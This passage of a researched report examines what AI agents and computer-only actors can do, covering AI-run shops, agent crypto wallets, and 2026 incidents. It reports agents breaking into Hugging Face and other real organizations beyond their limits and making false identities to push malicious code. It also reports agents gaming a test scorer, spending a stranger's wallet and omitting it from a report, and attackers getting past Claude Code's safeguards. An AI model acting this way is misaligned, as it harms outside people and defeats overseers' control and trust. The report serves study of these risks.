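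An agent that scores 89 percent misses about three checkpoints in a typical task, and one of them might be the amount on an expense claim. Steel.dev, a company that makes browser tools for AI agents, lists 32 percent as the best full completion rate it has tracked for OSWorld 2.0.

### Shops run by AI agents

These tests leave out parts of running a business, such as dealing with customers who lie. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They called the trial Project Vend and the shopkeeper Claudius. Claudius chose what to sell, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. Andon Labs' staff bought the goods, stocked the refrigerator and posed as the wholesaler.

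Claudius started with $1,000 and ended with a business worth less than $800. Employees talked it into discounts, and it bought tungsten cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. It also told some customers to send money to an account it had made up, and promised to deliver orders in person.

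A second phase later in 2025 went better, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic used newer models, gave them tools for tracking costs, required them to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, and added shops in New York and London. But customers could still fool the shopkeeper if they tried. A version of Claudius at The Wall Street Journal lost more than $1,000. Reporters there persuaded it to give away most of its stock, including a PlayStation 5, partly by showing it forged documents from its supposed board of directors.

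Andon Labs has also run simulations in which software plays the suppliers and customers. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year, partly by promising customers refunds and not paying them. The contrast with the newsroom suggests that these agents can manage stock and prices reasonably well but are too easy to cheat.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, each managed by an AI agent. The agents dealt with suppliers, chose what to sell and interviewed job applicants. People signed the leases, served as the legal employer and made the coffee. After its first few weeks, the café had taken in about $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its budget of about $21,000. Much of that spending was on one-time opening costs, but the agent also ordered 6,000 napkins.

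| Trial | Result | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase, 2025 | Lost over $200 of $1,000 | Bought goods, restocked, acted as wholesaler |
| Project Vend, second phase, 2025 | Few weeks with a loss | Restocked and supplied better tools |
| Wall Street Journal newsroom, 2025 | Lost over $1,000 | Restocked |
| Stockholm café, first weeks, 2026 | $5,700 in sales; over $16,000 spent | Signed the lease, employed the staff, served customers |

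All of these businesses began with someone else's money and legal identity, so they are weak evidence that an agent could start one alone. They are good evidence that it can make the daily decisions in a small shop. None has earned enough to matter to anyone worried about an agent building up resources.

### Wallets for agents

An agent that earned money would need somewhere to keep it. A bank must verify its customers' identities, which excludes an agent with no person behind it. But a cryptocurrency wallet requires only a secret key, which any program can generate.

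*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes a growing market in tools that provide this access. The exchange Coinbase offers a free kit that gives an agent a wallet. The x402 payment standard lets websites charge agents directly in stablecoins. Banks and card companies also let agents spend money, but from a customer's account.

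Terminal of Truths, the best-known agent with a wallet, received some of a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT and promoted it online until its holding was worth more than $1 million. A human developer oversaw the agent, and a large holding of a joke cryptocurrency is hard to sell without driving down the price.

Marino and Juels worry that nobody can stop or reverse such an agent's payments. This also puts the agent's own money at risk. An agent named Lobstar Wilde sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. An attacker got another agent, AIxbt, to send $100,000 by secretly giving it a command. A bank might have questioned or reversed either payment.

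Cryptocurrency also offers smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that can hold a payment and release it when some condition is met. An agent could use one to pay a stranger who doesn't trust it. But if the job is in the physical world, the contract has to rely on a person or sensor to report whether it was done. A smart contract therefore wouldn't have solved the problem for Ross Ulbricht, who had no such intermediary when he paid for murders that never happened.

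Some of the usual controls still apply. Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money often check identities, though Marino and Juels point out that some do so poorly. Stablecoin issuers can also freeze an agent's coins. An agent buying from ordinary shops would probably have to use an exchange or a stablecoin.

### What money buys at a distance

A customer with a working means of payment can rent servers by the hour and have them running within minutes. Online shops deliver almost any ordinary product. Some factories cut metal parts or assemble circuit boards from drawings submitted through a website, then ship them. Freight companies will carry the parts to a second factory for assembly, and storage companies will receive and keep the finished product. Nobody at these firms expects to meet the customer. An agent can also hire people for errands, though results so far have been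 mixed.

An agent with $100,000 could probably have a fairly complicated machine designed, made and delivered with nobody but the suppliers' staff acting for it in person. It would have trouble noticing that a part didn't fit, because it would depend on photographs and what the suppliers told it.

Sellers ask for more than money when the law makes them responsible for the buyer. Renting a van requires a driver's license, and importers have to register with customs. Suppliers of guns, prescription drugs and many dangerous chemicals have to check who is buying, and often whether the buyer has a permit. Landlords and lenders want a contract signed by someone they can sue.

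American law allows software to make binding contracts, but the contracts bind the person or company that uses the software. In Britain, every company needs at least one human director. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that US law would let someone set up a company, hand control to a program and then leave, resulting in a company that nobody owned. Other scholars dispute this, and a person would still have to set up the company.

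An agent with a cooperative owner doesn't face most of these obstacles, because it can use the owner's name. One person who registers a company and opens its bank account can enable an agent to sign up for services, pay suppliers and employ staff for years. An agent without such a person would have to deceive someone into doing this or fake an identity, and its earnings would no longer be lawful.

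## What have AI agents done to outside systems and people?

AI agents have already invented false identities. In July 2026, one did so without being told to deceive anyone, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent must break in and find a protected piece of data. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous uses of the models. It didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction.

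AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. But most of the actions were part of one long effort by one agent, so these figures are a poor guide to how often other agents would do the same.

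In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, which the maintainer refused to do. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

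The agent also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding assistants to run malicious code. One person suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment built for that purpose. Another agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to cooperate with agents working on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and reused accounts it had left behind.

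AISI has found no resulting harm, although a few actions had small effects outside the test. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

The false accounts resemble the ones that pressured XZ's maintainer on behalf of "Jia Tan." But Jia Tan did useful work for more than two years before adding the backdoor. The agent in the AISI test had at most three days and no reputation, so we can infer little from its failure about what a more patient agent could do. AISI says that several cases were close and depended on someone being alert.

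It is unclear why the agents went so far. Errors in some of the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means, which may have pushed the agents toward other methods. But in some runs, an agent did the same even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. The evidence is also mixed on whether the agents, in their reasoning, treated the people they contacted as real or as part of the test.

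### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Earlier that month, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, when the models left their test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder moved through several internal clusters (groups of linked servers) over a weekend. It reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had tampered with its public models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) adds that its models took ExploitGym solutions from Hugging Face's database. The models also entered four accounts on four other services using credentials left exposed online.

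The AI agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. They ran every destructive command they sent to Hugging Face's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result.

OpenAI later asked two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' records. The organizations identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. One agent found a way to get files out of Hugging Face, and within hours hundreds of others were using it.

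OpenAI first said that the models were looking for the test's answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce an answer to any problem before they attacked, and that they broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could make it accept answers obtained by cheating. On either account, hundreds of agents attacked a company for several days to get a better test score that had no value outside the test.

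Hugging Face's security team stopped the attack with the help of AI tools that sort its security alerts. OpenAI did not yet know that its models were responsible. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence that its models were involved on July 20.

Nobody has published the cost of the attack. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced credentials, brought in outside specialists and reported the attack to the police. For comparison, the four companies that hired remote workers through Matthew Knoot's laptop farm spent an average of more than $125,000 each checking and cleaning their systems. Hugging Face probably spent more because it had a larger problem, but that is a guess. OpenAI also paid for all the computing the attack used, and it had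 allowed some of the agents far more computing than its customers can buy.

### Three more break-ins, found in old records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

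In four of the six runs, the invented target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In every run, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued.

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. It needed an email address to open an account there, and a phone number to get an email address. It tried several ways of getting money for a phone number and failed, then found a free email provider that didn't require one. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network.

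Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay." It then returned to the view that everything was simulated, partly because the computer's clock gave the year as 2026.

In the third incident, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

The first two organizations Anthropic contacted hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational mistake than to a failure of the models' values. It has an obvious interest in that interpretation, but the false instructions support it, at least for the runs in which the model never recognized that its target was real. In the search for a phone number, the agent's lack of money ruled out one option, but a free service offered another.

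### What OpenAI disclosed in the autumn

More incidents became public in September and October 2026, many of them months after they happened. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported the first group on September 16. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, the models had concealed errors, misused credentials and moved files online. All the models were unreleased and in training or testing.

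The next group is more revealing because the agents were doing ordinary research tasks rather than taking a hacking test. They were gathering data in May and June, and when a website blocked them, they looked for another way in. *OpenAI’s AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report on four such attempts. The attempts on a University of New Mexico library and on Data USA, a public collection of statistics, apparently failed. Australian officials say a third attempt, on a national health institute, obtained no private information.

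The fourth, on June 18, got into the statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent accessed health spending totals and some files that weren't public, but officials have found no evidence that it accessed patients' records. Australia opened an investigation and criticized OpenAI for taking about three months to report the incident.

OpenAI's agents posted more than 50 images from ChatGPT users online, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*. This may be the clearest harm to private people in any of these incidents, though that is hard to judge without knowing what the images showed.

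Outside researchers found other incidents before OpenAI disclosed them. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. The Nightingale collective and other researchers then traced what seemed to be the same agents to at least 12 more websites. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes mostly minor nuisances. The agents made about 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki and requested one Vanderbilt University page tens of thousands of times. They also used other people's access keys to get crime statistics from an FBI website, but the statistics were already public.

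In October OpenAI disclosed four further incidents involving financial, medical and government data, two of which it rated "critical" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Models that were supposed to look up public data had forged access tokens and taken non-public records (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*).

On June 26, a model that was updating a cryptocurrency trading app had to run its code on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Sepolia charges fees in test tokens, and the model had none. After failing to get free ones, it checked 362 wallets whose recovery phrases (sets of words that work as passwords) were already public, found one with enough tokens, and spent them. The wallet held almost nothing of value. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón,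 2026) reports that the model considered whether it had permission and decided that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value.

The model then left the payment out of its report, and OpenAI discovered it only in an audit on September 25. By mid-October, OpenAI's public list of such behavior had 19 entries.

| Incident, 2026 | Task | Known result | How long before the operator found out |
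|---|---|---|---|
| AISI tests | Solve a hacking challenge | Maintainer refused the code; no known harm | Up to three days |
| Hugging Face | Solve hacking problems | Internal data and credentials taken; cost unpublished | About 11 days from the start |
| Anthropic's tests | Solve hacking challenges | Three organizations' systems entered | Up to about three months |
| Australian Medicare statistics | Gather data | Some non-public files reached | Unknown; Australia learned after about three months |
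| Cryptocurrency wallet | Update an app | Test tokens spent | Three months |

### People who use AI agents to break in

Some people use the same kind of agent to attack outsiders deliberately, which none of the people running these tests wanted to do. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed intruders using its programming agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organizations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The intruders got past the model's safeguards by splitting the attack into small requests and presenting it as defensive security work, according to dig.watch's *Anthropic uncovers a major AI-led cyberattack*. Anthropic published its findings that November and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group.

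Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. It looked for weaknesses in the targets' systems, wrote code to exploit them, collected credentials and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and built the system that gave Claude its tasks. They also made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to start exploiting a weakness and which data to take.

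The percentage is less dramatic than it sounds because it counts tasks, and choosing a victim is a single decision that barely affects the count but determines who gets hurt. Claude sometimes reported credentials that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the intruders had to check its results. They succeeded against only a small number of the targets. Some security researchers complained that the report lacked the technical details needed to verify it.

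In August 2025, Anthropic reported that someone had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers and emergency services, and had then threatened to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000, but Anthropic didn't report how much anyone paid. The person chose the victims, while Claude did much of the intrusion and helped work out how large a ransom each victim could afford.

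AI has had a smaller part in the known attacks on machinery. In August 2026, US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-written scripts to attack Siemens controllers in energy, water and manufacturing. OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the attacks as harm that has already happened. But the entry is AI-generated and doesn't identify any plant that stopped or machine that broke.

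Writing a script is also a much smaller task than running an attack. People apparently chose the plants and used the scripts, much as earlier hackers used tools they had downloaded. Such help may still matter, because not knowing enough about the equipment has stopped many attackers, and the intruder at the Mexican water utility got some of that knowledge from a model. But an attacker who knows which system leads to the controls still has more to do, as the attack on the Israeli food producer showed.

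According to AISI, standard security practice is still the most effective response as models become more capable, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has issued guidance on how to prepare. It is hard to say how much extra damage AI has caused so far, since many of the people using it in attacks would presumably have attempted attacks without it.

### How the harm compares with the human cases

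The agents that acted without instructions have done very little damage compared with the human cases. The only money they are known to have taken was test tokens, whereas the Binance thieves took billions of dollars. No one has reported that they broke a machine or injured anyone. They had the most control over an organization during their few days inside Hugging Face's clusters, but they never gained the kind of authority Jia Tan had over XZ.

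People directing AI agents have done more harm, but it is hard to tell how much of it the agents caused. The Binance thieves, for example, hijacked one of the exchange's AI tools, but they had also spent months deceiving its engineers.

The human and agent cases are hard to compare. The human cases are the largest from more than two decades, and most of the people in them were trying to get rich or break something. The agсents' incidents come from several months of testing, in which the agents were pursuing a test score or a table of statistics. Muneeb Akhter did far more damage than the agents with one working account because he was angry with his employer. The agents at Hugging Face had several credentials but only simulated their destructive commands. Nobody has published whether those commands would have worked, so the lack of damage may reflect the agents' goals as much as their abilities.

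The Binance thieves needed about 20 minutes to move most of the money. OpenAI took three months to notice that a model had used somebody else's wallet, and the break-ins that Anthropic found went back to April. These delays suggest that an agent trying to steal a large sum could have finished long before its operator noticed, although the owner of a full wallet would probably have noticed sooner.

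There may well be other incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic found many of the known ones only by searching detailed records of what their models did, and outside researchers found others from traces on public websites. A criminal running a freely downloadable model on a rented server won't publish such records. But the developers searched a large number of runs, and six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. That is far lower than the rate in AISI's tests, where the agents had internet access by design.

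### Safeguards that the testers had switched off

The usual objection to drawing broad conclusions from these cases is that the testers created the conditions for them. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI had deliberately removed or reduced the models' guardrails before the Hugging Face attack, and that the models had no goal of their own because OpenAI had told them to solve hacking problems. AISI also switched off the filters, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did.

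The removal of the safety filters is a good reason not to treat the incidents as a forecast of what ordinary customers will see, but it explains less about why the agents attacked outsiders. Filters block dangerous requests and actions, so removing them explains why nothing stopped the agents. It doesn't explain why an agent trying to find hidden data in a simulated network began inventing people on GitHub, though AISI never asked for deception, or why OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without being asked to.

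In the hacking tests, the agents chose additional targets themselves, but people had told them to break into something. Anthropic had also given its models a false reason to think they were allowed to attack every target. The research tasks are much better evidence that agents can break in without being asked. One agent looking up health statistics had no instruction to break in anywhere, but did so when the website blocked it. The wallet case is similar, since the task was to update an app. But these were also internal models, so these cases don't show how often released products do the same.

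Switching off the safeguards makes the tests more informative about how much an agent can do with a keyboard and screen, because when a model refuses to hack, testers learn little about whether it could. The tests may overstate what a lone agent could do, since the attack on Hugging Face used hundreds of agents and an unusually large computing budget, both supplied by OpenAI.

Safeguards on released models can also miss attackers and block defenders. The intruders Anthropic caught in 2025 got past them by posing as security staff. When security staff at Hugging Face asked commercial models to analyze the July attack, the safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from China that it could run on its own computers and that attackers can also download.

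## What has limited actors who had only computers?

The famous cases are mostly successes, so they make computer access look more powerful than it usually is. Several political scientists have argued that attacks through computers rarely achieve anything lasting. They were writing about states and responding to officials such as Leon Panetta, the US defense secretary who warned of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor" in 2012. Their reasons apply at least as strongly to an actor with a computer but no army.

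### Gartzke: the damage wears off

Erik Gartzke argues in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that what hackers could break is a poor guide to what they will break, because they also need a motive. Any driver waiting at a crossing could kill the pedestrians in front of the car, but drivers almost never do, because they would gain nothing. Gartzke thinks force is useful in politics in two ways. A state can seize what it wants, or it can hurt an enemy, or threaten to, until the enemy gives in.

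Hacking is a poor way to seize things because most of the damage is temporary. Engineers can usually restore power or reopen an airport soon after an attack. The victim is weaker in the meantime, but only an attacker with troops ready can exploit that. Gartzke asks what would have happened if Japan's bombs at Pearl Harbor had only disabled the American ships for a few days or weeks. Japan would have started a war with a much stronger country and gained almost nothing, unless it was about to invade the mainland.

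Hacking is a poor way to make threats because a threat needs proof, and a hacker who proves he can switch off a phone network shows its owner what to fix. By contrast, the United States could reveal its stealth aircraft in the 1990s without making them less dangerous. If the hacker stays anonymous, the victim also can't tell whether the person making the demands carried out the attack, or whether he would stop once he got what he wanted.

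Gartzke concludes that hacking mostly helps states that are already strong. In 2007, apparently Russian attackers disrupted Estonian websites, and Estonia improved its defenses in response. In 2008, hackers attacked Georgian websites while Russian troops invaded. These cases fit that conclusion but barely test it, because Gartzke doesn't compare them with a larger set of attacks by strong and weak states.

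Ransomware is a problem for the argument about threats, because the gangs get paid even though they are anonymous and have already revealed what they can do. Jason Healey (2026), in *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*, notes that they extorted $602 million from about 1,800 victims in 2021. The gangs don't need to prove they can do harm, because they do it first and then charge to undo it. Finding out how a gang got in doesn't unlock the files, so the victim still has a reason to pay.

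Coercion through cyberattacks probably works better on companies than on governments. A company can pay a million dollars and move on, while a government told to change its foreign policy has much more reason to refuse and rebuild. So Gartzke may well be right about conquest and political concessions, the goals he had in mind. But someone who wants money, or wants a factory to stop for a week, doesn't need to follow up with troops.

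### Lindsay: Stuxnet cost a lot and achieved little

Jon Lindsay argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that Stuxnet, the program that broke centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, was evidence against three common beliefs: that the internet helps the weak against the strong, that attacking is getting easier and defending harder, and that anonymity makes attackers impossible to deter. The program had seemed to be the best evidence for all three, but two powerful states had used it against a weaker one, it was very hard to build, and its makers had been careful not to provoke a war.

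In *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), an exchange with Lucas Kello, an Oxford scholar who believed that computers had revolutionized conflict, Lindsay added that the Bush administration had reportedly authorized $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear program. The money covered more than one project and excluded the staff and expertise that the American and Israeli intelligence agencies already had, so it isn't the cost of Stuxnet.

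Iran had neglected easy precautions, using default passwords and leaving publicly known flaws unfixed. Even so, the attackers spent years on planning and reconnaissance, and they designed Stuxnet to wear the centrifuges down instead of wrecking the plant at once. Lindsay infers that they feared discovery and that this limited how much damage they could do.

This is plausible, though slow damage may have been the better plan, since it left Iran's engineers looking for faults in their own machines. The size of the effect is also in dispute. *Strategic Cyber Effects*, a textbook chapter, cites Michael Hayden's estimate that Stuxnet delayed Iran's program by two to three years, but Hayden had directed both the NSA and the CIA, so he was not a neutral judge. The chapter also calls Stuxnet much cheaper than air strikes, though $300 million is still far more than most people with a laptop could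 afford.

Lindsay earlier treated Stuxnet as warfare, but *Age of Deception* (Lindsay, 2025) treats it as a secret intelligence operation. According to Healey's review, Lindsay now stresses that it gave Washington an option between war and doing nothing, helped dissuade Israel from attacking and encouraged Iran to negotiate. A modest effect can be very useful to a government that also has diplomats and bombers, but it would be less useful to an actor that had only the program.

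Healey mainly objects that we can learn little from Stuxnet about ordinary attacks, which rely on quantity. An operation against one guarded plant needs secrecy, but a criminal who tries thousands of companies can fail at most of them and still succeed overall. Healey also points to the worms (programs that spread by themselves) of around 2000, several of them written by teenagers. One of these worms, Sobig, may have caused $37 billion in damage. Such estimates are very rough, but even a tenth of that would be more damage than most states have deliberately caused with cyberattacks.

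### Maschmeyer: fast, powerful or controlled

Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), explains the disappointing results by how hacking works. A hacker acts through a system that someone else designed and owns. He has to stay hidden, because an owner who finds him can throw him out. Three things then pull against one another:

- Speed is the time from starting work on an operation to producing its effect.
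- Intensity combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are.
- Control is the hacker's hold over the system and over what happens when he uses it.

Maschmeyer concludes that a hacking operation can maximize at most two of speed, intensity and control, and that most operations are too slow, too weak or too unreliable to be of much use. Learning an unfamiliar system takes months, so hackers in a hurry make mistakes and lose control. Reaching more machines, or more sensitive ones, makes hackers more likely to be discovered unless they slow down. Limiting the damage to the intended targets takes extra work and reduces the number they can hit.

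He tested this on five Russian operations against Ukraine, four of them by Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | Two to three months | Computers down for up to 20 hours | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
| Blackout, 2015 | 19 months | About six hours without power | Staff switched to manual control |
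| Blackout, 2016 | 31 months | 75 minutes without power | Some commands went to the wrong addresses |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Six months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | It spread to some 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets hit | Most of the victims were in Russia |

The two 2017 operations, NotPetya and BadRabbit, are the best evidence because Sandworm used largely the same code in both. NotPetya was quick to build and cut Ukraine's economic output for the year by about half a percent. But it also spread out of Sandworm's control, hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft and led to American sanctions. Sandworm took twice as long to build BadRabbit, made its encryption reversible and relied on victims to install the program themselves. These changes gave Sandworm more control but eliminated nearly all of the effect.

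Five operations are a small sample, and few results would count against the theory. If an operation is both slow and weak, Maschmeyer can say that the hackers gave up speed and intensity for control. His claim that discovery leads to failure also looks doubtful, because discovery stops hackers only if someone acts on it. By his own account, the power companies attacked in 2015 had all found signs of the intruders months earlier, and none of them acted.

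Maschmeyer says that an operation that did well on speed, intensity and control would refute him. The Bybit theft comes close, since the thieves got a very large sum within weeks and the money went where they sent it. They had surely practiced on earlier victims, so the true preparation took longer. Still, an exchange's computers are built to send money, and the thieves only had to misuse that function. Ukraine's control systems are also built to open breakers, but staff can close them again, whereas a blockchain transfer is final. The trilemma seems to limit attackers most when they want machinery to do something its designers tried to prevent.

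In *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) replied to criticism from Healey by arguing that cyber operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. This claim is easier to defend, because an army needs the phones to fail on a particular morning, while a thief can wait for an engineer who wants a new job.

### What hacking did in Ukraine, and what missiles did

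On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat, whose customers included Ukraine's army. They got in through a badly configured remote-access device and reached the part of the network that manages customers' modems. They then sent ordinary management commands that overwrote the modems' memory.

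A cyberattack that Western governments blamed on Russia disabled tens of thousands of Viasat modems across Europe. Viasat had to ship about 30,000 replacements. A German manufacturer lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, but the turbines kept running.

Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first called the attack "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war." He later told the journalist Kim Zetter that the army had relied mainly on other connections and that the attack had not seriously disrupted its communications. Terminals for Starlink, another satellite network, began arriving within days. Gartzke considers this kind of attack, a brief disruption timed to help an invasion, the most useful. Russia failed to take Kyiv although the attack worked technically.

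The attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile phone company, did more harm to civilians. In December 2023 hackers erased thousands of its servers, and about 24 million customers lost service. Some air-raid warning systems stopped working. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been inside the company's systems since at least May. Kyivstar restored most service within about a week, and the security service reported no serious effect on the army.

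The closest comparison between cyberattacks and physical attacks comes from Ukraine's power grid, which Russia attacked both ways in the same week. On October 10, 2022, Sandworm used a substation's own control software to open its breakers, according to the security company Mandiant, which didn't report how many people lost power or for how long. Mandiant thought the group might have developed the attack in as little as two months, far less than for the earlier blackouts. That day Russia also began firing missiles and drones at power plants and substations across the country.

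Missiles have done far more damage to Ukraine's power supply than cyberattacks. The International Energy Agency reported in *Ukraine's Energy Security and the Coming Winter* (2024) that by the end of 2023 Russia had occupied, destroyed or damaged about half of Ukraine's generating capacity and had damaged about half of its large substations. Ukrainians lived with scheduled power cuts for months. A large transformer can take more than a year to be delivered, whereas someone can restore power after a breaker is opened by closing it again. As far as is publicly known, no cyberattack has caused a blackout lasting a whole day, although Tovkun, Semerenska and Adamov (2026), in *An overview of cyber attacks on critical cyber-physical systems and government infrastructures*, found that energy was the most frequent target among 22 attacks over a decade.

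In *The Myth of the Missing Cyberwar* (April 2022), David Cattler and Daniel Black, who worked on intelligence at NATO, pointed to the scale and coordination of Russia's first cyberattacks in the invasion of Ukraine and called them its biggest military success up to then. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment reached the opposite conclusion in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (December 2022). He judged that hacking may have helped the initial invasion modestly and had done negligible damage since. The later record supports Bateman's view on electricity. It is less clear on communications, because he wrote a year before the attack on Kyivstar.

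Russia's results also reflect the strength of Ukraine's defenses. Ukraine had eight years of practice and a lot of help from Western companies, which moved government data abroad and watched for intruders. Russia also had less reason to spend months hacking a substation it could hit with a missile. The missiles were expensive, though. Forbes Ukraine estimated that those fired on October 10 alone cost $400 million to $700 million.

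For an actor without missiles, what cyberattacks have achieved matters much more than how they compare with missiles. Their results include a week of disrupted phone service at a company with 24 million customers.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish capability, or what a system can do, from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago but far more power, because they have better tools, more knowledge and larger institutions. An AI system could likewise become much more capable without becoming much more powerful if nobody puts it in charge of anything.

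Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be slow to give AI systems power. Organizations take years to change how they work, and where mistakes are dangerous, they usually want evidence first that a system is reliable in less risky settings. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to focus safeguards on keeping capable systems from gaining power, for example by limiting a system's access, monitoring it and making it easy to stop. They consider this more dependable than trying to guarantee that a very capable system has good intentions.

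The Akhter brothers illustrate the distinction, since only the brother whose account still worked could delete anything. But the argument has a gap, because people can also take power nobody meant to give them. The Binance thieves stole credentials from people the company trusted, and "Jia Tan" earned authority over XZ and then misused it.

The fullest reply is *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very fast AI progress. They argue that adoption is already faster than Narayanan and Kapoor claim, because doctors, lawyers and programmers began using chatbots for serious work without waiting for their institutions. They also see no reason to expect AI abilities to stop near the human level, and they doubt that restrictions would hold a system that wanted to escape and was much more capable than its supervisors.

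Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The canvassing experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues already casts doubt on this, but giving to charity is only a mild case of acting against one's interests, so the prediction may still hold for bigger sacrifices.

In a later joint article in the magazine Asterisk, the two sides agreed that AI would remain a fairly normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that a system with that ability would not be normal if it arrived soon. Neither side disputes that capability and power are different, so most of their disagreement is about how soon such a system will arrive and how quickly people will rely on it.

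### Seven obstacles

The same difficulties turn up in most of the human cases. Some stopped the actor, while others only cost time or money.

| Obstacle | Blocked | Delayed | Raised the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for a body | Ulbricht's murder plots | Arson, while recruiters looked for someone willing | Laptop hosts' pay |
| Identity checks | Most attempts by Chapman's workers to get federal jobs | Little evidence | Stand-ins for drug tests and fingerprints |
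| Turning money into usable resources | Frozen stablecoins | Bitfinex bitcoins, mostly not laundered after five years | Launderers' fees |
| Specialist knowledge | ZionSiphon; Triton | The 2015 blackout | Stuxnet |
| Repair | The 2014 election attack | Not applicable | Blackouts, which the attacker would have to repeat |
| Arrest | Earl's plans in Mayfair | Little evidence | New recruits for handlers abroad |
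| Inability to hold territory | Any lasting control of land | Not applicable | Servers in places where police can reach them |

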